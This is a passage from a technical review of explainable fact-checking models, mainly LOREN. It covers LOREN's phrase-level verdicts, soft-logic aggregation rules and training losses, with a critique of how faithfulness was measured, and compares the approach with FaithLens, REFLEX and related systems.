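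Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 datasets. The table compares it with some leading models of the time on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts), a rating of the explanations, and the cost of checking about 1,200 claims.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Explanation rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 90.0 | $1.20 |
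| o3 | 82.1 | 93.5 | $8.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 56.3 | 71.9 | – |

FaithLens matches GPT-5.2 on verdicts at less than a hundredth of the cost, which is impressive for a small model. The ratings of its explanations are weaker evidence. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only when the verdict was correct. The scores therefore don't cover the explanations FaithLens writes when it is wrong, which is when a reader most needs the explanation to expose the mistake.

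People also compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with explanations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They found FaithLens more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but more readable in only 15% and less readable in 23%. These ratings, like others based on the text alone, do not measure faithfulness.

Two further results suggest that explanation and verdict are only loosely connected. Without the explanation reward, the explanations' rating fell from 90.4 to 84.7, but macro-F1 fell only from 86.4 to 85.7, so the reward mostly improved the writing. FaithLens also writes out its reasoning before the explanation. GPT-4.1 rated that reasoning at 75.5, and Si and colleagues conclude that it does not make a good explanation for users. The explanation may be a polished account that the model writes after it has already reached a verdict.

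### Steering a model towards better explanations in REFLEX

*REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, November 2025) tries to improve explanations by changing a model's internal representations as it runs. It addresses explanations that start with facts but drift into contradicting themselves or the verdict. The paper calls an explanation faithful when it has no such contradictions, even if neither the explanation nor the verdict depends on the other.

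They first trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on claims from fact-checking websites, using human-written explanations, to give a verdict and then an explanation. They compared its verdicts on the training claims with the original model's, and kept the claims that only one of the two models had judged correctly. They called the difference a gain in reasoning if training had corrected the verdict, and a loss of knowledge if it had made a correct verdict wrong.

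From these claims they computed steering vectors, lists of numbers that shift the network's representations in a chosen direction. REFLEX pushes the model towards the direction associated with reasoning gains or away from the one associated with knowledge loss, depending on which more increases the probability of the correct verdict. It then compares each token's representation h with the chosen vector s:

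a = (h · s) / (‖h‖ ‖s‖)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When many tokens in a passage score below zero, REFLEX cuts text from the explanation. This makes the explanation tidier, but the reader no longer sees everything the model wrote.

On RAW-FC, a dataset of fact-checked claims, Llama 2 scored a macro-F1 of 60.6 after training on explanations, and steering raised this to 65.0 using only 465 examples. L-Defense, which was trained on 32,240 explanations from ChatGPT, scored 61.2, and ChatGPT scored 44.4. The comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2025.

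Steering helped a newer model much less. Qwen 3, with eight billion parameters, gained 1.0 point on RAW-FC and 0.2 on AVeriTeC. Vectors taken from one dataset had unpredictable effects on another, raising Llama 2's score by up to 7.5 points and lowering Qwen 3's by up to 17.3.

REFLEX uses no evidence on RAW-FC, which is the most surprising part of its design. Kong and colleagues found that retrieved text often made Llama 2 worse, and argue that it brings in noise. But in their own results, evidence seems to have helped Qwen 3. When trained to predict verdicts from the claim and evidence, without explanations, it scored 63.2, while the best steered version scored 59.4. A model without evidence also cannot detect that a fact has changed since its training, as in the Halep example.

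ChatGPT rated the explanations, and people compared some of them in pairs. Steering lowered the average score for "misleadingness" from 1.90 to 1.79, where lower is better. Across versions of REFLEX, this score correlated at −0.96 with verdict accuracy, which Kong and colleagues take as a sign that explanations and verdicts improve together. But they define misleadingness by whether an explanation is consistent with the claim's label. If that means the correct label, an explanation that argues for a wrong verdict is misleading by definition, and the correlation would be strong even if the explanations did not affect the verdicts.

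### Where the written explanation places the error

A written explanation can name the false part of a claim, give the correct fact and connect the two, but models often omit at least one of these. For the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, GPT-3 wrote "Janet Leigh was capable of writing", which corrects the false word without giving a reason. E-BART gave the reason, that she "wrote four books between 1984 and 2002, including two novels", but the reader has to find the false word.

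An explanation can also correct something that the evidence does not contradict. One FEVER claim states that somebody known as "The Master of Nothing" directed the film *Marnie*. According to the evidence, the director was Alfred Hitchcock, sometimes called "The Master of Suspense". E-BART labelled the claim "refuted" and gave Hitchcock's real nickname. FEVER's label is "not enough information", and Brand and colleagues think that E-BART was right. But FEVER's label is defensible under the guideline for the claim that Shakira is Canadian, since a director can have two nicknames. E-BART's explanation is true and seems to point to an error, but it leaves out the assumption that Hitchcock had no other nickname.

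FaithLens has a related difficulty, because its negative verdict also covers claims that a document neither supports nor contradicts, and these may have no false part to find. Si and colleagues say that the explanations help users locate errors, but readability, helpfulness and informativeness do not measure whether an explanation names the right error. On RAW-FC, REFLEX can offer a correction only from the model's memory, so the reader has no passage to check it against.

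Citations would help with that, but an accurate citation can support an irrelevant sentence. An explanation of the election verdict might state, with a correct citation, that turnout was the highest since 1900. This explanation would pass the masking test without addressing who won.

Si and colleagues also tried splitting each claim into separate facts before checking it. This raised FaithLens's macro-F1 only from 86.4 to 86.6, and they conclude that the model doesn't need it. That is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but separate verdicts on the parts would help a reader find the error even if they didn't improve the score. Other researchers have written prompts that make a language model break a claim into predicates and check each one.

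## How LOREN finds the false phrase in a claim

LOREN splits a claim into phrases with grammar software instead of a prompt. It gives each phrase its own verdict and uses those verdicts to reach one for the whole claim. Chen and colleagues had only FEVER's labels for whole claims, so much of the method is designed to work without phrase labels.

### Turning phrases into questions

LOREN receives the five Wikipedia sentences that KGAT's retrieval method selects for each claim. A parser picks out the claim's noun phrases, and a tagger picks out its verbs. Another program recognises names and uses them to break long noun phrases into smaller ones. Adjectives become separate phrases. The claim "Donald Trump won the 2020 election" yields "Donald Trump", "won" and "the 2020 election". FEVER claims have 3.3 phrases on average, and LOREN handles at most eight per claim.

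For each phrase, LOREN produces two questions. One is the claim with the phrase blanked out, and the other is an ordinary question generated by the language model T5. A second language model, BART, takes both questions and the evidence as input and generates an answer. The answers in the table are the ones Chen and colleagues give for this claim, but the ordinary questions in the last two rows are made up.

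| Phrase | Fill-in question | Ordinary question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | ___ won the 2020 election. | Who won the 2020 election? | Donald Trump |
| won | Donald Trump ___ the 2020 election. | How did Donald Trump do in the 2020 election? | lost |
| the 2020 election | Donald Trump won ___. | What did Donald Trump win? | the 2020 presidential election |

The two kinds of question make up for each other's weaknesses. Either a place or a year could fill the blank in "He was born in ___", while an ordinary question would begin with "where" or "when". But T5 sometimes generates a bad ordinary question, which cannot happen with a fill-in-the-blank question.

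BART generates its answers instead of copying them from the evidence, because the evidence may use different words. For example, evidence that Biden defeated Trump may not contain the word "lost".

Chen and colleagues trained BART for this task on FEVER's 80,035 supported training claims. They hid one phrase at a time and treated the hidden phrase as the correct answer, so nobody had to write answers by hand. They left out refuted claims because the hidden phrase might be false, which would teach BART to give false answers.

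As a result, the visible part of the claim is always true in training, but in a refuted claim, the question may contain the error, as "What did Donald Trump win?" does.

### Local premises

LOREN next puts each answer back into the claim in place of the phrase. Chen and colleagues call the resulting sentence a local premise. The election claim has three:

- Donald Trump won the 2020 election.
- Donald Trump lost the 2020 election.
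- Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election.

Only the second local premise conflicts with the claim. It replaces "won" with the answer, "lost", and is otherwise the same, so "won" is the false phrase and the local premise is a corrected version of the claim. In one FEVER example, LOREN marked "number three" as false and gave "number one", from the evidence, as the correction.

Replacing a phrase inside the full sentence also helps when the claim and the evidence contain the same words in a different order, such as "Trump defeated Biden" and "Biden defeated Trump". LOREN would have to fill the blank in "Trump ___ Biden". A correct answer would be "lost to", and the resulting premise would contradict the claim.

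The correction depends on which phrase LOREN holds fixed. The first row of the table is debatable because, according to the evidence, the answer to "Who won the 2020 election?" is Joe Biden, not Donald Trump. With "Joe Biden" as the answer, "Donald Trump" would be a second culprit. Changing either "Donald Trump" to "Joe Biden" or "won" to "lost" corrects the claim, but making both changes gives "Joe Biden lost the 2020 election", which is false. So when LOREN marks several phrases, its answers are sometimes alternatives, and a program that applied all of them could replace one falsehood with another. In other claims, several phrases are wrong independently and all need replacing. The phrase verdicts don't show which case applies.

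LOREN keeps BART's three best answers for each phrase and joins the three resulting sentences to form the local premise. The networks that judge the phrase can then use the second or third answer if the first is poor.

### The aggregation rules

Write zᵢ for the verdict on phrase i and y for the verdict on the claim, and shorten the three labels to SUP, REF and NEI. The aggregation rules are

- y = REF if zᵢ = REF for at least one phrase;
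- y = SUP if zᵢ = SUP for every phrase;
- y = NEI otherwise.

For the election claim, the phrase verdicts are SUP, REF and SUP, so the claim's verdict is REF. A refuted phrase takes priority over a phrase with too little evidence. If the claim were that Donald Trump, a keen golfer, won the 2020 election, the evidence might not mention golf, but it would still refute the claim.

Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022) also reached these rules for natural language inference in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*. In their example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The premise entails the rest of the hypothesis but doesn't mention the surfboard, so the whole pair is neutral.

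The rules treat a claim as a list of conditions that must all hold, but some claims are structured differently. For example, "Trump or Biden won the 2020 election" is true even though one of the two men lost. In *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the same rules in their system, EPR, and claim only that the rules "oftentimes" work for entailment.

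The rules also depend on splitting the claim into sensible phrases. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) uses the example of the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, for which the evidence is that she also wrote four books. If a program splits the claim into "was incapable" and "of writing", and matches these with "she also wrote four" and "books", neither pair makes sense alone. QA-NatVer, which builds proofs in natural logic, tries longer and shorter phrases and picks the best combination. Without this step, its accuracy on FEVER fell from 64.0% to 56.3%. LOREN uses one fixed set of phrases for each claim, but it is less exposed to this problem because it compares whole sentences, and the local premise "Janet Leigh was capable of writing" makes sense on its own. But if the error lies in how two phrases combine, LOREN has no single phrase to replace.

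### Rules for probabilities

For each phrase, the network produces three probabilities, such as 0.05 for SUP, 0.90 for REF and 0.05 for NEI, rather than a definite label. One could take the most probable label for each phrase and apply the rules above, which Chen and colleagues call hard logic. Training cannot use hard logic directly, because a small adjustment to the network usually leaves the most probable label unchanged, so the result doesn't show whether the adjustment helped.

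Soft logic replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on probabilities. LOREN takes its version from Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. If a and b are the probabilities of two statements, "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Applied to a claim's phrases, this gives

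P(SUP) = ∏ P(zᵢ = SUP)

P(REF) = 1 − ∏ (1 − P(zᵢ = REF))

P(NEI) = 1 − P(SUP) − P(REF)

The symbol ∏ means that the values for all the phrases are multiplied. The first formula gives the probability that every phrase is supported. In the second, the product is the probability that no phrase is refuted, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one phrase is refuted. The third formula assigns the remaining probability to NEI.

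Here is an invented example for the election claim:

| Phrase | SUP | REF | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| won | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| the 2020 election | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Whole claim | 0.043 | 0.905 | 0.052 |

The probability of SUP is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.043. The probability of REF is 1 − 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.905, and the remainder is 0.052. One badly supported phrase brings SUP close to zero, as the hard rule requires. REF is slightly higher than the 0.90 for "won" because each of the other phrases also has a small chance of being false.

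### Why long claims look doubtful

Under the soft rule, those small chances add up as the number of phrases grows. Suppose a claim has eight phrases, the most LOREN allows, each with probabilities of 0.95 for SUP, 0.03 for REF and 0.02 for NEI. The hard rule returns "supported" because SUP is the most probable label for every phrase. The soft rule gives SUP only 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, with 0.22 for REF and 0.12 for NEI. With three phrases, SUP would be 0.86.

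The two rules can return different verdicts. If each of the eight phrases has a probability of 0.90 for SUP, 0.08 for REF and 0.02 for NEI, the soft rule gives the claim 0.43 for SUP and 0.49 for REF, which makes "refuted" the most probable verdict. But no phrase is a culprit, so the reader can't find out which part of the claim is false.

Multiplying the phrase probabilities is valid if the phrases have independent chances of being false. A claim that makes eight assertions is then more likely to be false than one that makes three. But phrase verdicts on one claim are rarely independent, because they come from the same network and the same evidence. If the evidence is about the wrong election, for example, several verdicts will probably be wrong together.

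King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, face the same problem when they estimate whether an AI agent has completed a task. They split "the task succeeded" into smaller claims, have a language model estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. They also give limits that hold however the smaller claims depend on each other. The probability that all n claims are true is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and at least the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. For the eight phrases at 0.95, the limits are 0.95 and 0.60, so LOREN's 0.66 is close to the lowest possible value.

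Those two limits are also what two other well-known versions of soft logic return. The table applies all three versions to the eight phrases, with a REF probability of 0.03 each:

| Version | "a and b" | "a or b" | All supported | Any refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (LOREN) | ab | a + b − ab | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if negative | a + b, or 1 if larger | 0.60 | 0.24 |

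The Gödel version avoids the problem with long claims, but its result depends only on the weakest phrase, so the training program gets no information about the others. Li and colleagues warn of a similar difficulty with the Łukasiewicz version. Once a long "or" has reached 1, small changes to its parts no longer change the result.

The product has mostly done better in experiments. In *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and do arithmetic with them, using rules in place of some of the labels. With 1,000 labelled digits, the best product version recognised 96.3% of digits, against 95.8% for Łukasiewicz and 95.0% for Gödel. The margins are small, and a second product version, which differs only in how it defines "if", scored 95.1%. LOREN's rules contain no "if", so these results only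 weakly support its use of the product.

King and colleagues combined the same sets of probabilities in different ways, so their results are more directly relevant to LOREN. They measured calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success. On one set of office tasks, the error was 0.13 for the product, 0.22 for the lower limit and 0.28 for the smallest probability. On a set of programming tasks, the errors were 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20. The product may do well partly because language models tend to be overconfident about each step, and multiplying lowers the combined probability. If so, the result might not hold for a network whose phrase probabilities are already accurate.

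EPR combines the phrase scores differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying them made the entailment score so small that it caused difficulties in training. They used the geometric mean instead, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Eight phrases at 0.95 then give a score of 0.95, as would any other number of phrases at 0.95. For contradiction, EPR takes the largest value among the phrases. As a result, a false phrase affects the verdict less than it does in LOREN. On the invented election example, EPR's formulas give 0.28 for SUP and 0.72 for REF, while LOREN's give 0.04 and 0.905.

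### Learning phrase verdicts without phrase labels

Some datasets have marked errors. *MisSpans* (2026) marks the false segments in fake news, using genuine reports as the reference. It also separates segments that conflict with the genuine report from those the report never mentions, much like the distinction between REF and NEI. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tests whether models such as GPT-5.4 can tag the incorrect words in a Japanese text after seeing six examples. Chen and colleagues considered it unrealistic to add such markings to FEVER by hand.

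LOREN treats each phrase verdict as a latent variable, a quantity the model uses but the training data do not contain. Some phrase verdicts explain FEVER's label for the claim better than others. If the claim is refuted, at least one phrase should be refuted, and if it is supported, all of them should be supported.

Four parts of LOREN work together on this, and the table lists them with the other symbols in the formulas below.

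| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The claim and its evidence |
| z | The verdicts on all the phrases, z₁, z₂ and so on |
| y, y* | A verdict on the claim, and FEVER's correct verdict |
| p(z given x) | The prior, a first guess at the phrase verdicts |
| q(z given y, x) | The phrase network, which predicts phrase verdicts using a verdict on the claim |
| p(y given z, x) | The claim network, which predicts the claim's verdict using phrase verdicts |
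| qᵀ | The verdict probabilities that the soft rules derive from the phrase network's output |
| θ, φ | The adjustable numbers in the claim network (θ) and the phrase network (φ) |

In principle, LOREN could compute the probability of a claim's verdict by considering every possible combination of phrase verdicts:

p(y given x) = Σ p(y given z, x) × p(z given x)

The sum covers every combination of phrase verdicts, of which there are 27 for three phrases and 6,561 for eight. Each term is the probability of one combination multiplied by the probability of the claim's verdict if that combination is right.

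Training also needs the reverse, the probability of each combination once the claim's verdict is known, and Chen and colleagues consider this too difficult to compute exactly. They use a standard shortcut called variational inference, which trains a second network to estimate it. This is the phrase network, q. During training it receives the correct verdict as input, so its task is to find phrase verdicts that would account for a verdict it already has. The loss for this part is

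L_var = −E[log p(y* given z, x)] + KL(q(z given y*, x), p(z given x))

E is an average over phrase verdicts drawn from the phrase network. The first term is small when, given those phrase verdicts, the claim network gives the correct verdict a high probability. The term is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 1.61 if it is 0.2. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which CICD also uses. Here it measures how far the phrase network's verdicts are from the prior. Minimising the loss raises a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct verdict. Statisticians call this limit, which is the negative of the loss, the evidence lower bound, though "evidence" here does not refer to Wikipedia sentences.

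Sampling a definite label for each phrase brings back the problem of sudden jumps. So LOREN uses definite labels to compute predictions, but calculates its adjustments from a smooth approximation of those labels.

### Where the first guess comes from

The prior comes from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT already trained for natural language inference on MNLI. LOREN uses it without further training. Chen and colleagues run it once over the data before training LOREN, with each local premise as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Contradiction becomes REF, neutral becomes NEI and entailment becomes SUP. "Donald Trump lost the 2020 election" contradicts the claim, so the prior should favour REF for "won". The other two local premises entail the claim, so their phrases should start as SUP.

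The aggregation rules alone do not determine which phrase is false. They are satisfied if "won" is refuted and the rest supported, but also if "the 2020 election" is the only refuted phrase, or if all three are refuted. The last case is the easiest for a network to produce, since it can just copy the claim's verdict onto every phrase, which Chen and colleagues call an "interpretability shortcut". The phrase verdicts would then be consistent with the claim's verdict, but the explanation would be useless because it would not single out the false phrase. The prior discourages copying because it gives different phrases different starting points and the KL term penalises moving away from them.

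An error in a local premise can therefore bias the prior. If BART wrongly outputs "won" for the second phrase, the local premise is identical to the claim and the prior will favour SUP. The phrase network can then identify the phrase as false only if it overrides that prior.

### Training the network to respect the rules

L_var does not include the aggregation rules, so the claim network could learn a labelling in which REF on a phrase means something other than "refuted". Chen and colleagues prevent this with distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output of another, the teacher.

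The idea of a teacher built from rules comes from *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, by Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016). One of their rules is that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same tone as B. At each step of training, they adjusted the student's predictions to fit the rule better, called the result the teacher, and trained the student to match both the teacher and the correct labels.

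In LOREN, the student is the claim network. The teacher is the verdict that the soft rules derive from the phrase network's output. The loss is the distance between them:

L_logic = KL(p(y given z, x), qᵀ)

In another invented case, the claim network gives the election claim probabilities of 0.03 for SUP, 0.94 for REF and 0.03 for NEI. With the phrase verdicts from the earlier table, the rules give 0.043, 0.905 and 0.052, and the loss is only 0.01. If the phrase network had instead given "won" 0.90 for SUP and 0.05 each for REF and NEI, the rules would give the claim 0.77 for SUP and 0.10 for REF, and the loss would be 1.99. Training can remove most of this loss by moving the verdict on "won" back to REF.

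The full loss combines the two parts:

L = (1 − λ) × L_var + λ × L_logic

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the rules have no influence, to 1, where no term would directly reward the correct verdict on the claim. Chen and colleagues normally set it to 0.5. Hu and colleagues instead started with a small weight on the teacher and raised it during training, because a teacher derived from an untrained network is not worth imitating.

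L_logic depends on both θ and φ, so minimizing it moves the claim network towards what the phrase verdicts imply and also moves the phrase verdicts towards what the claim network predicts. Suppose the claim network has learned to predict "refuted" whenever a claim contains "did not". L_logic then falls if the phrase network marks some phrase of such a claim as refuted, whether or not the evidence contradicts that phrase.

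Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, later combined latent variables with logical rules to check the reasoning of language models, another task where correct labels are expensive. One of their rules requires a verifier's judgements to remain consistent under negation. Across ten datasets, their verifier averaged 95% of the performance of one trained with labels.

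### Alternating between the claim and its phrases

When LOREN checks a new claim, it does not have the correct verdict that the phrase network received in training. Each network needs the other's output: the phrase network takes a claim verdict as input, and the claim network takes phrase verdicts. LOREN gets started by assigning the phrases random verdicts and then alternates:

1. The claim network predicts the claim's verdict from the current phrase verdicts, the claim and the evidence.
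2. The phrase network predicts new phrase verdicts from that claim verdict, the local premises, the claim and the evidence.
3. The two steps repeat until the verdicts stop changing, usually after two or three rounds.

For the election claim, the random starting labels might be NEI for "Donald Trump", SUP for "won" and REF for "the 2020 election". The claim network could still predict "refuted", because its input also includes the evidence that Biden defeated Trump. Given that verdict, the phrase network should label "won" as REF and the other two phrases as SUP, because only the local premise for "won" conflicts with the claim. The claim network then receives these new labels and predicts "refuted" again, so the process stops.

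An earlier claim verdict influences the final phrase verdicts, which in turn influence the final claim verdict, so LOREN fits neither predict-then-explain nor explain-then-predict. If the claim network starts with a wrong answer, the phrase network takes that answer as given and may produce phrase verdicts to match. In that case, agreement between the two networks over two or three rounds is not evidence that either is right.

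### A network makes the final decision

The aggregation rules shape LOREN's training, but the trained claim network produces the verdict on a claim. Aly and colleagues point out this difference between LOREN and systems that apply such rules directly.

The claim network receives the phrase verdicts, a representation of the claim together with all its evidence, and a weighted average of the representations of the local premises. The weights in that average come from what Chen and colleagues call culprit attention, which compares each local premise with the evidence as a whole. The claim network could therefore reach its verdict from the claim's wording or directly from the evidence, and give the phrase verdicts little weight. Changing "won" from REF to SUP would change the verdict under the aggregation rules, but it might not change LOREN's. Chen and colleagues report that LOREN and the rules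 agree on more than 96% of claims but, as with E-BART, this agreement does not show that LOREN's verdict depends on the phrase verdicts.

If a network makes the final decision, it may be able to correct for a wrong phrase verdict. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, though, the teacher that applied the rules was generally more accurate than the student that learned from it.

Stacey and colleagues' system also learns verdicts on parts of a sentence from labels for the whole, but unlike LOREN, it discards its sentence-level predictions after training and applies the rules to the parts. If any part has a contradiction score above 0.5, the verdict is contradiction. The network scores each part with the rest of the hypothesis hidden, so a give-away phrase elsewhere cannot affect the score. Some parts may make no sense alone, so the system also scores longer stretches made of neighbouring parts.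 Stacey and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on SNLI, which suggests that LOREN may not need the extra network to get good verdicts, although SNLI supplies a single short premise and FEVER requires a search for evidence.

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes a compromise. A network first predicts a label for the whole pair of sentences, but the system returns "contradiction" only if it also finds a contradictory part. If it finds none, it returns "neutral". Under that rule, a system could not call the election claim refuted without identifying a contradictory phrase, though the whole-sentence prediction could still come from a shortcut.

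## How well LOREN's phrase verdicts explain its claim verdicts

LOREN adds phrase verdicts without giving up accuracy. On FEVER's test set, it gave the correct verdict for 76.42% of claims and reached a FEVER score of 72.93%. The fairest comparison is with KGAT, because both systems use the same retrieved sentences. When both used the same large version of BERT, LOREN gave the correct verdict for 74.43% of claims and KGAT for 73.61%. The best version of KGAT, which uses a relative of RoBERTa, reached 75.96%. LisT5, which led the FEVER rankings at the time, reached 79.35% with a language model almost ten times as large.

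Better retrieval would not fix most of LOREN's errors. On the supported and refuted claims in the development set, accuracy rose only from 86.12% to 88.92% when the researchers supplied the annotators' evidence, so about four fifths of the errors remained.

### Finding the culprit

Chen and colleagues took 100 refuted claims at random from the development set and marked by hand the phrases that made each claim false, an average of 1.26 per claim. LOREN identified these phrases with a precision of 75.8%, a recall of 75.9% and an F1 of 74.3%. A program that marked every phrase as false would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only about 38%, because a typical claim has 3.3 phrases. LOREN's precision is about twice as high, although it was trained without phrase labels.

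The sample is small. The researchers marked only phrases that LOREN had already extracted, so the score does not count errors in words that the grammar software left out.

LOREN's success depends heavily on the prior, its first guess at the phrase verdicts. A natural language inference model normally supplies this prior, but Chen and colleagues tried two replacements. One used LOREN's culprit attention to mark one or two phrases as refuted. The other gave every label the same probability.

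| Prior | Claim accuracy | Agreement with the rules | Culprit precision | Culprit recall | Culprit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference model | 81.14 | 96.11 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| Culprit attention | 80.93 | 97.25 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| Uniform | 80.85 | 97.08 | 34.1 | 78.8 | 46.1 |

With only 100 claims, the difference between the first two F1 scores could be due to chance. The uniform prior is clearly worse. It led LOREN to give every phrase in a claim the same verdict, which is the shortcut the prior is meant to discourage.

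The local premises matter just as much. Chen and colleagues checked BART's answers for 238 phrases from 60 claims. Its first answer was correct for 95% of phrases in supported claims, 84% in claims with too little evidence and 79% in refuted claims, where the question may contain the error. When the evidence had no information about a phrase, they counted an answer that repeated the phrase as correct. But such an answer biases the prior towards "supported" when the right label is "not enough information".

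### Whether agreement shows faithfulness

Chen and colleagues measure faithfulness by how often the claim network's verdict matches the verdict that the aggregation rules derive from the phrases. The 96.11% in the table is for the soft rules, which use probabilities. A reader who sees only the phrase labels would apply the hard rules, which agree with the claim network 92.94% of the time, so for about one claim in fourteen the displayed labels imply a different verdict from the one LOREN gives.

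Even perfect agreement would not show that the verdict depends on the phrases. The next table shows results for different values of λ, the weight on the rules in training. The third column gives the accuracy of verdicts that the soft rules derive from the phrases alone.

| λ | Claim accuracy | Accuracy of the rules' verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.10 | 51.92 | 53.90 |
| 0.3 | 80.98 | 78.75 | 93.14 |
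| 0.5 | 81.14 | 79.66 | 96.11 |
| 0.7 | 80.92 | 80.28 | 96.79 |
| 0.9 | 80.28 | 80.02 | 98.43 |

Without the rules, agreement falls to 53.90%, and Chen and colleagues accept that the phrase verdicts are then meaningless as explanations. Yet claim accuracy is only 0.04 points lower than at λ = 0.5. The claim network evidently doesn't need meaningful phrase verdicts to reach this accuracy, since it also receives the claim and all the evidence. A network trained at λ = 0.5 might still use them, but the accuracy figures don't show that it does.

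Training also encourages high agreement, because one part of the loss penalises disagreement. The network can reduce that penalty without explaining anything. With the uniform prior, agreement was 97.08%, higher than in the standard version, although about two thirds of the phrases LOREN marked as culprits were not culprits. The phrase network also receives the claim's verdict as input, so the phrase verdicts may simply follow from it.

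One experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to testing whether LOREN's claim verdicts depend on its phrase verdicts. They replaced all of BART's answers with blanks to simulate a complete failure of that component. Culprit precision fell to 36.0%, but the accuracy of the claim verdicts dropped little, which they attribute partly to the evidence still containing the answers. So LOREN can reach the right verdict while its explanation no longer locates the error. The result doesn't settle the question, because labelling every phrase "refuted" would still point to the right verdict for a refuted claim.

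Low agreement would have been strong evidence against Chen and colleagues' explanations, and they checked for it. They also compared the explanations with human labels, which Wu and colleagues did not do for CICD. On a poster about LOREN, they ask that an explanation be faithful, accurate and "debuggable", meaning that it helps people find where the system went wrong. The evidence for accuracy is good. The evidence for faithfulness shows that the explanation is consistent with the verdict, which is weaker than showing that the explanation produced it.

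### Changing one phrase verdict

A direct test would change one phrase verdict and check whether the claim's verdict changes accordingly. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test, though it would need no new training. For the election claim, a researcher would start from LOREN's final phrase verdicts, which are "supported" for "Donald Trump", "refuted" for "won" and "supported" for "the 2020 election". They would then change one label, keep every other input the same and run the claim network only once, because in a second round the phrase network could change the label back.

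| Change | Verdict the rules require |
|---|---|
| "won" becomes supported | supported |
| "won" becomes not enough information | not enough information |
| "the 2020 election" becomes not enough information | refuted, as before |

The result would be the share of changes after which the claim network gives the verdict in the right-hand column. The last row is a control, because a network that changed its verdict after any change at all would pass the first two rows. If the verdict almost always followed the rules, the phrase verdicts could fairly be called reasons for it. If it stayed at "refuted" regardless of the changes to "won", the 96% agreement would come from both networks using the same evidence.

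One objection is that the network's response to the altered inputs might not reflect its normal behaviour, because it would rarely have received evidence that refutes a claim alongside phrase verdicts that all support it. Researchers could reduce this problem by starting with claims for which two phrase labels are almost equally probable, so that either label would be a normal input.

LOREN could also return the rules' verdict instead of the claim network's, as Stacey and colleagues' system does. This would lower accuracy from 81.14% to 79.66% at λ = 0.5 and by 0.64 points at λ = 0.7, which seems a small loss. But the phrase network would still take a claim verdict as input, so the claim network would influence the verdict indirectly unless the designers removed that input too.

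### The Ashley Cole error

LOREN wrongly gave the claim "Ashley Cole is Iranian" the verdict "refuted". The evidence describes Cole as an English footballer born in London. But as in the Shakira example, a person can have two nationalities, so FEVER's label is "not enough information".

For the phrase "Iranian", BART's answer was "European", which gave the local premise "Ashley Cole is European". The poster lists the resulting probabilities:

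| | SUP | REF | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Cole | 0.981 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Iranian | 0.014 | 0.520 | 0.466 |
| Whole claim, by the soft rules | 0.014 | 0.522 | 0.464 |

The claim's probability of REF is 1 − 0.996 × 0.480 = 0.522. Moving 0.03 of probability from REF to NEI for "Iranian" would have produced the right verdict.

Chen and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of common sense, to BART's answer and to the retrieved evidence. A better answer might not have helped, because "Ashley Cole is English" does not rule out Iranian nationality either, although an inference model could easily treat the two as contradictory.

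This example best supports the "debuggable" part of their argument. A reader who sees "European" offered as the correction for "Iranian" can see that someone can be both, and so distrust the verdict. The near tie between REF and NEI is another warning that the label "refuted" alone would not give. Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that LOREN was uncertain about the decision. However, these probabilities for the whole claim come from the rules, while the claim network made the decision and may have given its verdict a much higher probability.

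### Errors that belong to no single phrase

FEVER suits LOREN because its annotators usually made a false claim by changing one thing, as the average of 1.26 culprits suggests. Other false claims contain no false phrase. For example, "Trump defeated Biden" only reverses the roles.

For the claim "Trump defeated Biden", LOREN can fill the blank in "Trump ___ Biden" with "lost to", but its other two questions, "___ defeated Biden" and "Trump defeated ___", are based on false assumptions. Nobody defeated Biden in that election, but BART was trained on supported claims, where every question has an answer, so it will probably produce one anyway. If it answers "Biden" to both, the local premises are "Biden defeated Biden", which is absurd, and "Trump defeated Biden", which repeats the claim.

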